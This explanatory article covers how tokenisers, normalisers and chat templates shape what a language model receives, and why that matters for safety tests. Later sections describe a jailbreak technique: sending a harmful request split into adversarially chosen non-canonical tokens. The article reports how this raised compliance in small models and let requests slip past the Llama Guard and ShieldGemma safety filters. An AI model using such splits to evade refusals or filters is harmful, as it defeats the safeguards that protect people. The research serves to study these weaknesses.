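# How tokenisation and text normalisation affect the safety behaviour of language models

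## What happens to a prompt before a language model reads it?

Tokenisation turns text into tokens, the numbered units that a language model takes as input. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number. The language model, a program that predicts the next token from the tokens so far, receives the text only in this form. Other software may tidy the text before tokenisation, a step called normalisation, and chatbots put markers around every message to show who is speaking.

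These steps matter for safety because companies train their models to refuse certain requests, and researchers test that training with written prompts. Two prompts that look identical on a screen can reach a model as different numbers, and the same prompt can reach two models as different numbers. The tokeniser is therefore part of every such test, even if the test's designers never examined it.

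Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers do this after training the model on an enormous body of text, using comparatively little data, as Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) point out in *Adversarial Tokenization*. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal. Models also refuse harmless requests by mistake, for instance when someone asks how to kill a stalled computer program.

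A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request that it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks add text before or after the request, and others present it as fiction. Studies usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that they count as answered instead of refused. A judge, either a person or a model, decides whether each answer counts as harmful. Human judges are slow and expensive, but Geh and colleagues note that model judges often fail to detect a reply that neither refuses nor properly answers the request.

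### Characters, code points and bytes

The sentence "tiktoken is great!" is a convenient example because OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows the numbers that tiktoken, the company's open-source tokeniser, turns it into. The sentence has eighteen characters, including the two spaces. Unicode, the international standard for text, assigns each character a number called a code point. The code point is 116 for t, 32 for the space and 33 for the exclamation mark. Characters that look alike can have different code points, such as 97 for the Latin letter a and 1072 for the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it.

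Computers store code points as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, usually using a scheme called UTF-8. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, so the example sentence is eighteen bytes long. Characters in other scripts take more. The Japanese for "happy birthday", お誕生日おめでとう, has nine characters and takes 27 bytes.

### Cleaning and pre-splitting

Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, describes four stages between raw text and the model. A normaliser cleans the text, a pre-splitter cuts it into word-like chunks, the tokenisation algorithm breaks each chunk into tokens, and a final stage adds any special tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Components*, only the tokenisation algorithm is required.

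Normalisers differ a good deal. Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* shows that the normaliser for the lower-case version of BERT, a Google model from 2018, turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?". It would leave "tiktoken is great!" unchanged, because that text has no capitals or accents. Other normalisers apply one of Unicode's standard normalisation forms, and some tokenisers have no normaliser at all.

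Pre-splitting sets boundaries that no token may cross. Hugging Face compares three models on the sentence "Hello, how are you?", typed with two spaces before "you". BERT's pre-splitter cuts at spaces and punctuation and discards the spaces, including the extra one. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, keeps each space and attaches it to the following word, and the extra space becomes a separate chunk. The pre-splitter of T5, another Google model, cuts only at spaces, so "Hello," and "you?" each stay in one piece, and it also discards the extra space. A stray double space in a test prompt therefore changes the input to GPT-2 but not to BERT or T5.

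Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024 with openly downloadable parameters and tokeniser, uses a more elaborate rule, which PyTorch's *TikTokenTokenizer* gives in full. A chunk of letters can include one preceding space or symbol, punctuation forms separate chunks, and digits form groups of at most three, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. The rule splits the example sentence into four chunks: "tiktoken", " is", " great" and "!".

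### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Most current tokenisers split the chunks using byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a way to compress files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation programs, which had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not translate words outside them. The method has a learning phase, which the developer runs once, and an encoding phase, which runs on every prompt.

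The program starts learning from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a dictionary of the words low, lowest, newer and wider. A dot marks the end of each word. The table below shows their four merges, assuming each word occurs once.

| Merge | Pair joined | low | lowest | newer | wider |
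|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r · | w i d e r · |
| 1 | r and · | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| 2 | l and o | lo w · | lo w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| 3 | lo and w | low · | low e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| 4 | e and r· | low · | low e s t · | n e w er· | w i d er· |

After the fourth merge, no pair occurs more than once, so further merges would not be useful. The vocabulary now holds the eleven starting symbols (ten letters and the dot) plus one for each merge, fifteen in all.

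To encode a word, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. For example, "lower", which is not in the dictionary, starts as l o w e r ·. The first merge makes it l o w e r·, the second lo w e r·, the third low e r·, and the fourth low er·. The tokeniser has encoded an unseen word as two pieces, which in this case also make grammatical sense.

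The way "lower" is split depends partly on luck. At the start, five pairs tie at two occurrences each, and the published example merges r and the dot first. If the program had merged w and e first, "lower" would have been split into lo, we and r·. Real tokenisers learn from far more text and make tens of thousands of merges, but their splits are also based on frequency counts, not meaning.

OpenAI's tokeniser for GPT-4o (2024) splits the sentence "tiktoken is great!" into the six tokens "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!", numbered 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0. The tokeniser for the earlier GPT-4 also produces six tokens, but splits the first word into "t", "ik" and "token". OpenAI also runs the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" through four of its tokenisers and gets three different splits. The two oldest keep "establishment" whole, a later one splits it into "establish" and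 "ment", and the GPT-4o tokeniser splits it into "est" and "ablishment".

Unigram tokenisers, such as T5's, work in the opposite direction from byte-pair encoding. They start with a large vocabulary and discard the tokens whose removal does the least damage. Each remaining token has a score, and the tokeniser splits a text in the way those scores make most probable. The term "byte-level" describes a tokeniser's starting symbols, not its algorithm, and many models, including GPT-2, combine it with byte-pair encoding. A byte-level tokeniser starts from the 256 possible bytes, whereas a character-level one would need more than 130,000 Unicode characters to cover everything, by Hugging Face's count. Byte-level tokenisers can therefore encode any text, though a token may contain only part of a character. All four OpenAI tokenisers split the second character of the Japanese birthday greeting across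 two tokens. The whole greeting takes fourteen tokens in the oldest tokeniser and eight in the newest.

### One string, many splits

The Llama 3 tokeniser splits "penguin" into [p, enguin], but Geh and colleagues point out that [peng, uin] is also possible, since both tokens are in the vocabulary. They define a tokenisation of a string as any sequence of vocabulary tokens that reproduces the string when joined. The canonical tokenisation is the one the tokeniser produces by applying its merges in order until none applies, and all others are non-canonical.

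The number of possible splits grows quickly with a string's length. "Penguin" has six gaps between its seven letters, and each gap can be cut or left uncut, so the word would have 2^6 = 64 splits if every substring were in the vocabulary. A string of n characters has at most 2^(n−1) splits, which is about 6 × 10^29 for a sentence of 100 characters. Real vocabularies lack most substrings, so the true count is lower. With the fifteen symbols of the toy vocabulary, "lower" has nine valid splits (three ways to build "low" times three ways to build the ending), and the canonical one is low er·.

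Models train on canonical splits but can make some sense of others. Zheng, Liu, Ahia and colleagues (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that instruction-tuned models lose fairly little accuracy on non-canonical splits, while *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports large differences between languages and between models. However, typing "penguin" into a chat window never produces [peng, uin], because the tokeniser always returns the canonical split. A token sequence is reachable if some text, sent through the normal interface, would produce it. Sending any other sequence requires an interface that accepts token numbers directly.

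### The chat template

A language model only continues text. Mistral AI's *Tokenization* explains that developers make it converse by training it on dialogues in a fixed layout, from which it learns to fill in the assistant's part. This layout, called the chat template, consists of the fixed markers and text around each message. Plain labels such as "User:" would work badly because a user might type the same thing in an ordinary message, so developers prefer rare strings or special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for structure.

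Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* sets out the template for Llama 3. If the user sends only "tiktoken is great!", the prompt opens with a start-of-text token, number 128000. A header follows, made up of the word "user" between tokens 128006 and 128007, and then a blank line. The message's own tokens come next, and token 128009 ends the turn. The prompt closes with a second header, containing "assistant" instead of "user", which cues the model to begin its reply. One published implementation, *llama-3.2-from-scratch / tokenizer.py*, also normalises the message slightly by stripping spaces and line breaks from both ends.

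These additions take up a noticeable share of a short prompt. For several GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, OpenAI estimates three extra tokens per message and three more to start the reply. With one more token for the word "user", the six-token example becomes thirteen tokens. OpenAI warns that the count may vary between models.

Special tokens are numbers, and whether typing their written form produces those numbers depends on which tokeniser function the programmer calls. In Llama 2, the predecessor of Llama 3, the start-of-text token is number 1. PyTorch's *Fine-Tuning Llama3 with Chat Data* shows that typing this token's three-character written form into a message produces three ordinary tokens instead, 529, 29879 and 29958. The independent tokeniser library *splintr 0.9.1* has a function that does produce the special numbers, and its tests check this by feeding in the written forms of Llama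 3's special tokens.

Templates also change between versions of a model. Mistral AI's documentation shows that the templates for its successive tokenisers differ by single spaces around the instruction tags. Meta's example prompt for Llama 3.1 has a system message (the developer's standing instructions) that opens with two lines of dates. The layout has to match the one from training "exactly" for effective use, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*.

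The model receives the prompt as a single list of whole numbers, which contains no letters. It looks up a stored vector for each number and computes with those vectors. Only the special tokens that mark the boundary indicate which numbers came from the user's message and which came from the template.

### Who controls each step

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can inspect and alter every step between the prompt and the model. In sample code for vLLM, an open-source program for running models on one's own machines, the user's script loads the tokeniser and applies the chat template. A hosted model, which people reach through a company's service, normally accepts text, and the service applies the template and tokenises the text where users can't see it. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* describes its interface as splitting text into tokens internally. Fireworks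 AI's *Create Chat Completion* describes an exception, a hosted service that also accepts token numbers and leaves the template and tokenisation to callers who send them. Whoever runs the model may also run a safety filter, a separate classifier that screens prompts or answers.

| Step | Model run locally | Hosted, accepts text only | Hosted, accepts token numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and code points | Researcher | Researcher, until the text reaches the service | Researcher |
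| Normalisation | Researcher, who can switch it off | Company | Researcher |
| Pre-splitting and tokenisation | Researcher, who can choose a non-canonical split | Company | Researcher |
| Chat template and special tokens | Researcher, who can alter or omit them | Company | Researcher, within the limits the service sets |
| Final list of numbers | Visible to the researcher | Usually hidden | Researcher supplies it |
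| Safety filter | None, unless the researcher adds one | Company | Company |

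## Why does encoding a prompt without the tokeniser not make the result independent of it?

A researcher who tests a hosted model can encode a request on her own computer, paste the encoded text into a chat window and record whether the model refuses, all without seeing the company's tokeniser. Her finding still depends on that tokeniser, because it splits the encoded text into the tokens that the model processes.

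### The path from request to answer

The mistake is easier to see with the whole path written as a formula:

p(answer | T(N(W(E(x)))))

The formula reads from the inside out. The plain request is x. An encoder E rewrites it, for example in base64, which writes bytes as letters and digits. An instruction wrapper W adds the researcher's text, such as "Decode this word:". N is the normaliser, T is the tokeniser, and p is the probability that the model gives a particular answer when it receives the resulting tokens. The formula leaves out the chat template, which stays the same whichever encoder the researcher picks.

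The encoder's only input is x, so E(x) is the same string whichever company's model it is sent to. But the model receives the output of the tokeniser T. If two tokenisers split the string differently, the two models receive different tokens and can give different answers.

A crude hypothetical model refuses whenever it receives the token "enguin" and answers otherwise. Given the word "penguin", it would refuse with Llama 3's split, [p, enguin], but answer with a tokeniser that produced [peng, uin], even though the researcher typed the same letters both times.

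Real models are not this crude, but the tokeniser also influences them in a second way. Developers train a model on one tokeniser's output, so the tokeniser shapes p itself as well as its input. The same token number can stand for unrelated text in another tokeniser, so nobody can swap a finished model's tokeniser and keep everything else the same. Testing how a model would behave with another tokeniser would therefore mean training a different model. This is a good reason to agree with *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), which treats tokenisation as a core modelling decision rather than a preprocessing step.

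### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A sentence such as "the attack is independent of the tokeniser" could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The method needs no tokeniser | A description of how the researcher builds the prompt |
| The result held on the models tested | Those models' answers |
| Behaviour would be the same under any tokeniser | Answers from models that differ only in their tokenisers |

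The way the researcher built the prompt establishes only that the method needs no tokeniser. This is useful because anyone with a chat window can repeat the test. The claim about the tested models rests on measurements of those models as the companies ran them at the time, each with its own tokeniser. Neither claim covers what would have happened with a different tokeniser.

The claim that behaviour would be the same under any tokeniser, or invariance for short, would be true in two situations. One is that every tokeniser splits the prompt in the same way. If all tokenisers worked byte by byte, for instance, T would make no difference to the comparison. Real tokenisers don't agree to this extent. The other is that the models respond only to the text, however their tokenisers split it, and that training with different tokenisers has left them with the same tendency to refuse. In symbols, for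 any two tokenisers T and T′ with normalisers N and N′, and any wrapped and encoded prompt s in the test:

p_T(answer | T(N(s))) = p_T′(answer | T′(N′(s)))

The subscripts are there because each tokeniser comes with its own trained model. No experiment can be expected to show exact equality, so a tester would check whether refusal rates fall within a margin fixed in advance, say two percentage points. The test would be expensive because it requires training several models that differ only in their tokenisers, giving them all the same safety training, and sending them all the same encoded prompts. Splitting identical text in different ways within one model is much cheaper, but it misses any effect the tokeniser had during training.

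### "Penguin" in base64

Base64 takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time and splits them into four groups of six bits, each of which selects one character from a list of 64. If the last group has fewer than three bytes, equals signs pad the output to four characters. In "penguin", the letters "pen" become cGVu, "gui" becomes Z3Vp, and the final "n" becomes bg==, so the whole word becomes cGVuZ3Vpbg==.

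Putting one space in front of the word moves every letter along by one place, which changes the groups. The encoder takes the space with "pe", then "ngu", then "in", and produces IHBlbmd1aW4=. Both encoded strings have twelve characters, but they match only in the last, an equals sign. A stray space in the researcher's script can therefore change almost the entire encoded prompt.

The Unicode normalisation forms don't change either string, because both contain only ASCII characters (the first 128 in Unicode), which are already in normalised form. Other kinds of clean-up can corrupt the encoded text. Base64 distinguishes capitals from small letters, so a normaliser that lower-cases its input, like the one for the lower-case version of BERT, would turn the first string into cgvuz3vpbg==. That decodes to seven bytes, of which only the last, the letter n, is correct.

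The tokeniser still has to split the string, whatever the normaliser does. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) lists the pre-splitting rules of fourteen widely used tokenisers. The table applies two of those rules by hand and adds ByT5, a Google model whose tokeniser treats every byte as a token.

| Tokeniser | cGVuZ3Vpbg== | IHBlbmd1aW4= |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first cut | cGVuZ, 3, Vpbg, == | IHBlbmd, 1, aW, 4, = |
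| Multilingual BERT, first cut | cGVuZ3Vpbg, then the equals signs | IHBlbmd1aW4, then the equals sign |
| ByT5, final tokens | 12 single characters | 12 single characters |

GPT-2's rule splits text wherever letters, digits and punctuation meet, so its tokeniser needs at least four tokens for the first string and at least five for the second, with a maximum of twelve for either. The exact number depends on the tokeniser's learned merges, which are listed in full on Hugging Face. Llama 3's rule splits each string in the same places as GPT-2's, but its vocabulary is more than twice as large, so the final tokens may still differ. The tokeniser of BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, can learn tokens that contain both letters and digits, such as Z3V, which GPT-2's cannot.

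These cuts don't follow the structure of the code. The four characters Z3Vp stand for "gui", but GPT-2's first cut splits them into Z, 3 and Vp. A model that decodes the string has to recover the letters from pieces that don't line up with them. How well it does this depends on its training, and a model that misreads the string may answer a different question, which makes the reply hard to score.

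The text around the code can also change how it is split, even though the encoder's output stays the same. In "Decode this word: cGVuZ3Vpbg==", GPT-2's rule joins the space to the code, so the first chunk of the code is " cGVuZ". If the researcher puts the code on its own line in quotation marks, Llama 3's rule joins the opening mark to the letters, so the first chunk is `"cGVuZ`.

### TokSuite: fourteen models that differ in their tokenisers

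The base64 example shows only that the tokens differ. To test whether behaviour differs too, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models, each with a different existing tokeniser. The tokenisers included those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2, with vocabularies ranging from ByT5's 259 tokens to about 256,000. All the models have the same architecture, with about one billion parameters outside the token tables, and were trained for 100,000 steps on the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text.

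The models also started from the same random values. Models with different vocabularies need different tables of token vectors, so Altıntaş and colleagues merged the fourteen vocabularies into one and gave each entry a single starting vector. Two models whose tokenisers both contain the token "dog" therefore began with the same vector for it.

The test has 4,941 items. It begins with forty easy questions in English, such as "The capital of France is", each with four possible endings. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and then altered them in ways real users might, with typos, missing accents, the wrong keyboard or look-alike letters from another alphabet. Another 64 questions cover arithmetic and science. The questions are easy so that a wrong answer to an altered one probably comes from the alteration.

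The main measure is the relative drop in accuracy:

(accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

A model that answers 95% of the original questions and 76% of the altered ones has a relative drop of 20%. The table gives the results for eight of the fourteen tokenisers. TokenMonster is an independent project with an unusual algorithm, XGLM is a multilingual model from Meta, and Tekken is Mistral AI's tokeniser.

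| Tokeniser | Vocabulary size | Accuracy on original questions | Average drop | Drop on Unicode styling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 76% | 17% | 51% |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 86% | 22% | 11% |
| ByT5 | 259 | 80% | 22% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 85% | 24% | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 84% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 87% | 26% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 | 151,646 | 88% | 26% | 57% |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 85% | 27% | 54% |

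The clearest effect is in the last column, for Unicode styling, which means writing text in circled, double-struck or similar decorative characters. It reduced accuracy by 51% to 61% in thirteen models but by only 11% in the one with XGLM's tokeniser. XGLM's normaliser uses NFKC, a Unicode form that replaces many decorative characters with plain ones, so its model mostly received ordinary text. NFKC helps little with a second set of formats, which includes upside-down and hyphenated text, and on that set XGLM's model had the largest drop of any model, 53%. The same test prompt can therefore be a serious obstacle to one model and nearly normal text to another because of N alone.

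TokenMonster had the smallest average drop in accuracy despite a small vocabulary learned only from English. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that it represents a word more consistently than other tokenisers, for instance by using the same token for "hello" with and without a space before it. But its result is harder to interpret because it also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions, and a relative measure makes a model that starts low look better. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 63% accuracy on altered questions for TokenMonster and 65% for Qwen 3. This is only a rough guide, because the two averages weight the questions differently, but it suggests that TokenMonster's model loses less accuracy than Qwen 3's without scoring higher on the altered questions.

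A small change to a question can make some models fail. All fourteen models matched the unit m^3 to volume in plain text. Only eight did when it had dollar signs around it, as in the typesetting language LaTeX, and only two did when the 3 also had braces around it. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week made six models fail. This is partly an ordinary spelling problem, since "weak" is a different word. But every model received the same misspelling, so the text alone can't explain why the other eight still answered correctly.

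Noise such as typos and scanning errors caused an average drop of 21% outside English, compared with 15% in English. In Turkish, moving one space in "gün sayısı" (number of days) makes the Llama 3.2 tokeniser cut the phrase into fragments that don't match its words. ByT5 receives the same bytes in a slightly different order.

### How far the comparison holds

Some of the differences between tokenisers may be chance. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama 3.2 version three times from different random starting values and got average drops of 24%, 26% and 27%. Thirteen of the fourteen tokenisers had drops between 22% and 27%, so a gap of two or three points between two of them is weak evidence of a real difference. The XGLM result is far too large to be chance, since the three runs varied by only two points on Unicode styling. TokenMonster's 17% is also well outside the range of the repeated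 runs, though nobody repeated the TokenMonster run.

The amount of training text is a second complication. Each model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, but a token covers more text in some tokenisers than in others. The ByT5 model was trained on 100 gigabytes of text, the GPT-2 model on 264 and the XGLM model on 477. Using equal text would have meant unequal numbers of training steps, which Altıntaş and colleagues considered the worse problem. They also compared four tokenisers on identical text, where the drops were 23% for Llama 3.2, 24% for Gemma 2, 24% for Comma (an open tokeniser with 64,000 tokens) and 25% for Qwen 3.

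They take this as confirmation that the amount of text doesn't explain robustness. The check is reassuring about overall levels, but Comma's advantage in the main experiment, a drop of 22% against 26% for the other three, disappeared on identical text. The check also covered only four tokenisers and left out TokenMonster, ByT5 and XGLM, whose results were the most distinctive.

The check on model size has a similar gap. All three models used the Llama 3.2 tokeniser, so the check can't show whether the differences between tokenisers persist at 7 billion parameters. The average drop was 26% at 300 million parameters, 26% at 1 billion and 22% at 7 billion, while accuracy on the original questions rose from 78% to 87% and then 93%. The largest model handled noise better, but its drop on Unicode styling was 60%, slightly worse than the smallest model's 57%. This suggests that increasing model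 size doesn't remove the weakness to styled text.

Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, tested the same fourteen models on standard benchmarks with unaltered text. Average scores differed by 4.5 percentage points across the five languages. On an analogy benchmark, scores ranged from 36% to 82%. Tokeniser choice therefore affects performance on ordinary text too.

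They also point out that the models range in total size from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters, because a larger vocabulary needs a larger table of vectors. Part of any difference between the models could come from this extra capacity. It doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the correlation between vocabulary size and average score was statistically significant only in Italian, and the models with the XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma 2 tokenisers, all with around 250,000 tokens, were spread across the ranking.

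A tester may not be able to establish invariance by comparing the tokenisers alone. Lopardo and colleagues tested 29 measures of tokenisers, including the average number of tokens per word, on three collections of models in nine languages. None reliably predicted benchmark performance, and several were associated with better performance on one task and worse on another. Benchmark performance is not the same as refusal, but these results give testers no reason to expect that such measures would predict refusal.

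TokSuite's biggest limitation for safety testing is that its models had no safety training. The test scores them by which of the given endings they assign the highest probability, so they never refuse. It also focuses mostly on changes that ordinary users make, rather than encodings such as base64. TokSuite is good evidence that behaviour on a fixed string can depend on the tokeniser, but it does not estimate how much a refusal rate would change. The change could be smaller than these accuracy figures if safety training made models respond to meaning however the text is split, or larger if it relied on familiar spellings.

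### Does success on many models show independence?

Someone could object that this is too strict, because if an encoded prompt gets answers from ten models with ten different tokenisers, that is evidence that the tokeniser doesn't matter.

Success on ten models is some evidence of independence, because it shows that the method doesn't rely on a peculiarity of one tokeniser, such as a rare token that only one company's vocabulary contains. If the ten success rates were also nearly equal, any tokeniser effects would have to be small or be cancelled by other differences every time, and such cancellation becomes less plausible with each model added. A tester with access only to hosted models can't get much better evidence than this.

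The models differ in much more than their tokenisers. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of Qwen 3 and Llama 3, which differ in training data, training length and architecture, so comparing them reveals little about their tokenisers. Equal results can also hide the effects of these differences. Two models might each answer 60% of a set of encoded requests even though one model's tokeniser makes the encoded text easier to read and adds twenty points to its rate, because that model's stricter safety training takes twenty points away.

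TokSuite contains some evidence of how large these other differences can be. Altıntaş and colleagues also tested models released by companies, several of which use the same tokenisers as models in the suite. With the Qwen 3 tokeniser, the suite's model had an average drop of 26%, compared with 17% for Qwen3-1.7B, the company's model nearest to it in size, and 11% for Qwen3-8B. With the Gemma 2 tokeniser, the drop was 26% for the suite's model and 17% for the company's smallest one. Changing the training while keeping the tokeniser fixed therefore moved the result by about as much as, or more than, the entire range across the fourteen tokenisers. These figures are difficult to reconcile with the paper's claim that tokeniser design is the dominant factor in robustness. They do support its warning about comparing finished models, because differences this large could easily hide a tokeniser effect.

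Ten models from TokSuite are also not ten independent trials, because many of its tokenisers share design features. Seven of the fourteen use pre-splitting rules taken or adapted from OpenAI's GPT models, and most use byte-pair encoding. A result would be stronger evidence if it also held for a byte-level tokeniser and for one with a strong normaliser.

"Success" can also mean only that a model answers at least some of the requests. By that standard, a method works on a model that answers 90% of them and on one that answers 30%. There may be differences this large among ten models to which a method reportedly "transfers", whereas invariance would require similar rates. The argument for independence is strongest when a study publishes each model's rate and the rates are close. Even wide differences wouldn't prove that the tokeniser was responsible, since a gap between Llama 3 and Qwen 3 could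 just as well come from their data or their safety training.

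## Does a model behave the same when identical text is split differently?

The cleanest way to test whether a finished model responds to the text alone is to run a single open-weight model, keep the text fixed and change only the token boundaries. For example, a researcher might send "penguin" once as [p, enguin] and once as [peng, uin]. This removes the differences between companies' models, so only the split can explain a consistent difference in the answers.

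On ordinary questions in English, the better models answer nearly as well with an unusual split as with the canonical one. Refusals have been less robust, at least in small models and with splits that researchers chose in order to weaken refusals.

### Distance from the canonical split

Geh and colleagues measure how far a split is from the canonical one with an edit distance that adds one for each token inserted and nothing for each token deleted. The distance is therefore the number of tokens in the new split that the canonical split doesn't have in the same place. [peng, uin] is at distance 2 from the canonical [p, enguin] because both of its tokens are new. Splitting the word into seven single letters gives a distance of 6, because p was already a token.

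The vocabulary from the byte-pair encoding example has only fifteen symbols, so we can show every split of "lower". Each cell below gives one split's distance from the canonical split, low er·.

| Beginning | er· | e r· | e r · |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| lo w | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| l o w | 3 | 5 | 6 |

A shortcut in the paper's appendix counts boundaries instead of tokens and gives smaller numbers, such as 1 instead of 2 for lo w er·. For longer strings, most splits are at a distance of about half the number of characters from the canonical split, so one drawn at random from all possible splits is usually far from canonical.

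Zheng and colleagues use a simpler measure, the number of tokens divided by the number in the canonical tokenisation. The split lo w er· scores 1.5, and the split into six single symbols scores 3.

### Ordinary questions

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions, on 20 benchmarks. Eleven were multiple choice, and nine required a written answer. The models received the questions in canonical splits, in random splits and as single characters. The random splits only cut canonical tokens into smaller ones, so they never produced a split like [peng, uin], which removes a canonical boundary. The table shows how much of its canonical performance each model kept on average.

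| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The "up to" 93.4% and 90.8% in the paper's abstract are the shares of performance kept by the best of the three models. The averages also overstate how well the weaker models do, because guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. On one set of school science questions with four options, OLMo 2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when it received the text as single characters. This counts as keeping 43% of its performance, but guessing alone would score about 25%.

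A different split can also make a model more accurate. The Llama 3.1 tokeniser groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. With this split, the model got 36.5% of sums with ten-digit numbers right. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the same digits from the right, as 1, 000 and 000, it got 70.2% right.

Losses are larger outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* reports that, across 27 languages and six tasks, random splits reduced average performance by 24% for Llama 3.1, 11% for Qwen 3 and 10% for Gemma 3. Unusual splits normally have more tokens than canonical ones, but most of the drop remained when the token counts were within 5% of the canonical number, so the position of the boundaries matters too. Larger models did somewhat better. On mathematics problems, the drop for Qwen 3 was 21% at 4 billion parameters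 and 16% at 14 billion.

### Which training stage makes models robust?

Zheng and colleagues traced the robustness to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on example instructions paired with good replies. Before that stage, a base model has only learned to continue text and handles unusual splits badly. When base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama received instructions split into single characters, at most 32% of the words they wrote were on a list of 10,000 common English words. One reply began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, and later stages added little.

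To find out which part of fine-tuning was responsible, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter base Llama model, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The normal procedure gave a spelling score of 0.79, where 1 means that every word was on the list. The score fell to 0.07 without a chat template, and to 0.18 when they kept the template but replaced the instruction and reply with two halves of a single passage. A plain "Question" and "Answer" layout worked about as well as the original template. The model therefore seems to need examples in which the prompt and reply are separate turns with a marked boundary between them.

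Their explanation is that models treat an unusually split word as a misspelt one. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 both repeated such words correctly more than 90% of the time, so they could recognise the words. But when asked which of two words contained a spelling mistake, the base model scored 48% and the instruction-tuned model 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A base model continues in the same apparently careless style, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned to reply in normal prose whatever the prompt looks like. If this is right, an unusual split might affect refusals much as a real misspelling would.

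### Refusals

None of those 20 benchmarks measures refusal. Geh and colleagues measured it on three small models: Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). For each harmful request, they used an automatic search to find a split that made a compliant reply more likely, without changing the wording. They generated 32 replies per request and scored each from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that gives higher scores to more useful answers to the harmful request. The table gives the mean scores on three published sets of requests.

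| Model and split | AdvBench (520 requests) | Malicious (100) | Masterkey (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, canonical | .023 | .176 | .272 |
| Llama 3, chosen split | .275 | .517 | .451 |
| Gemma 2, canonical | .020 | .042 | .219 |
| Gemma 2, chosen split | .150 | .104 | .290 |
| OLMo 2, canonical | .015 | .036 | .231 |
| OLMo 2, chosen split | .214 | .238 | .370 |

The score rose in all nine comparisons. Many half-useful replies can produce the same mean as a few very useful ones, so Llama 3's mean of .275 doesn't imply that it answered 27.5% of the requests. Geh and colleagues also report an attack success rate, which counts only replies that GPT-4o mini gave the top harmfulness score of 5. On AdvBench, this rate rose from 1.1% to 23.7% for Llama 3, from 0.6% to 6.1% for Gemma 2 and from 0.3% to 10.8% for OLMo 2.

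These increases are large for a change that leaves the text unchanged, but established methods that alter the text around a request were more effective against two of the models. On AdvBench, the best of three such methods scored .429 on Gemma 2 and .447 on OLMo 2, well above the chosen splits. On Llama 3, the best of them scored only .073.

The main experiment compares canonical splits only with splits chosen to be damaging, not with random ones. It therefore shows that harmful splits exist for many requests, but not how harmful a typical non-canonical split is. Some of the increase in harm may come from using any non-canonical split, and some from picking the most damaging of many.

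Geh and colleagues did try random splits in a smaller experiment, where they plotted the StrongREJECT score against distance from the canonical split. The canonical split tended to score lowest. Llama 3's score rose with distance and then fell, which they suggest is because the model gradually loses the meaning of the request. OLMo 2's score kept rising. They sampled 16 splits at each distance and 32 replies to each split, but they used only one harmful request, and the shape of the curve could be quite different for another.

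The models are also far smaller than the ones most people use. The drop in accuracy on ordinary questions shrinks somewhat with size, but the effect on refusals may not. A larger model may be better at recognising a harmful request that is split in an unusual way, and also better at answering it. The largest of the three models, OLMo 2, had a bigger increase on AdvBench than Gemma 2.

### Safety filters

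The chosen splits also got more requests past two safety filters. Llama Guard shares a tokeniser with Llama 3, and ShieldGemma shares one with Gemma 2, so Geh and colleagues could test each filter on the splits they had already chosen for the corresponding chat model. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each filter classified as safe.

| Filter and split | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
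|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, canonical | 3.3% | 9% | 33.3% |
| Llama Guard, chosen split | 16.2% | 16% | 55.6% |
| ShieldGemma, canonical | 53.3% | 79% | 80.0% |
| ShieldGemma, chosen split | 63.3% | 86% | 86.7% |

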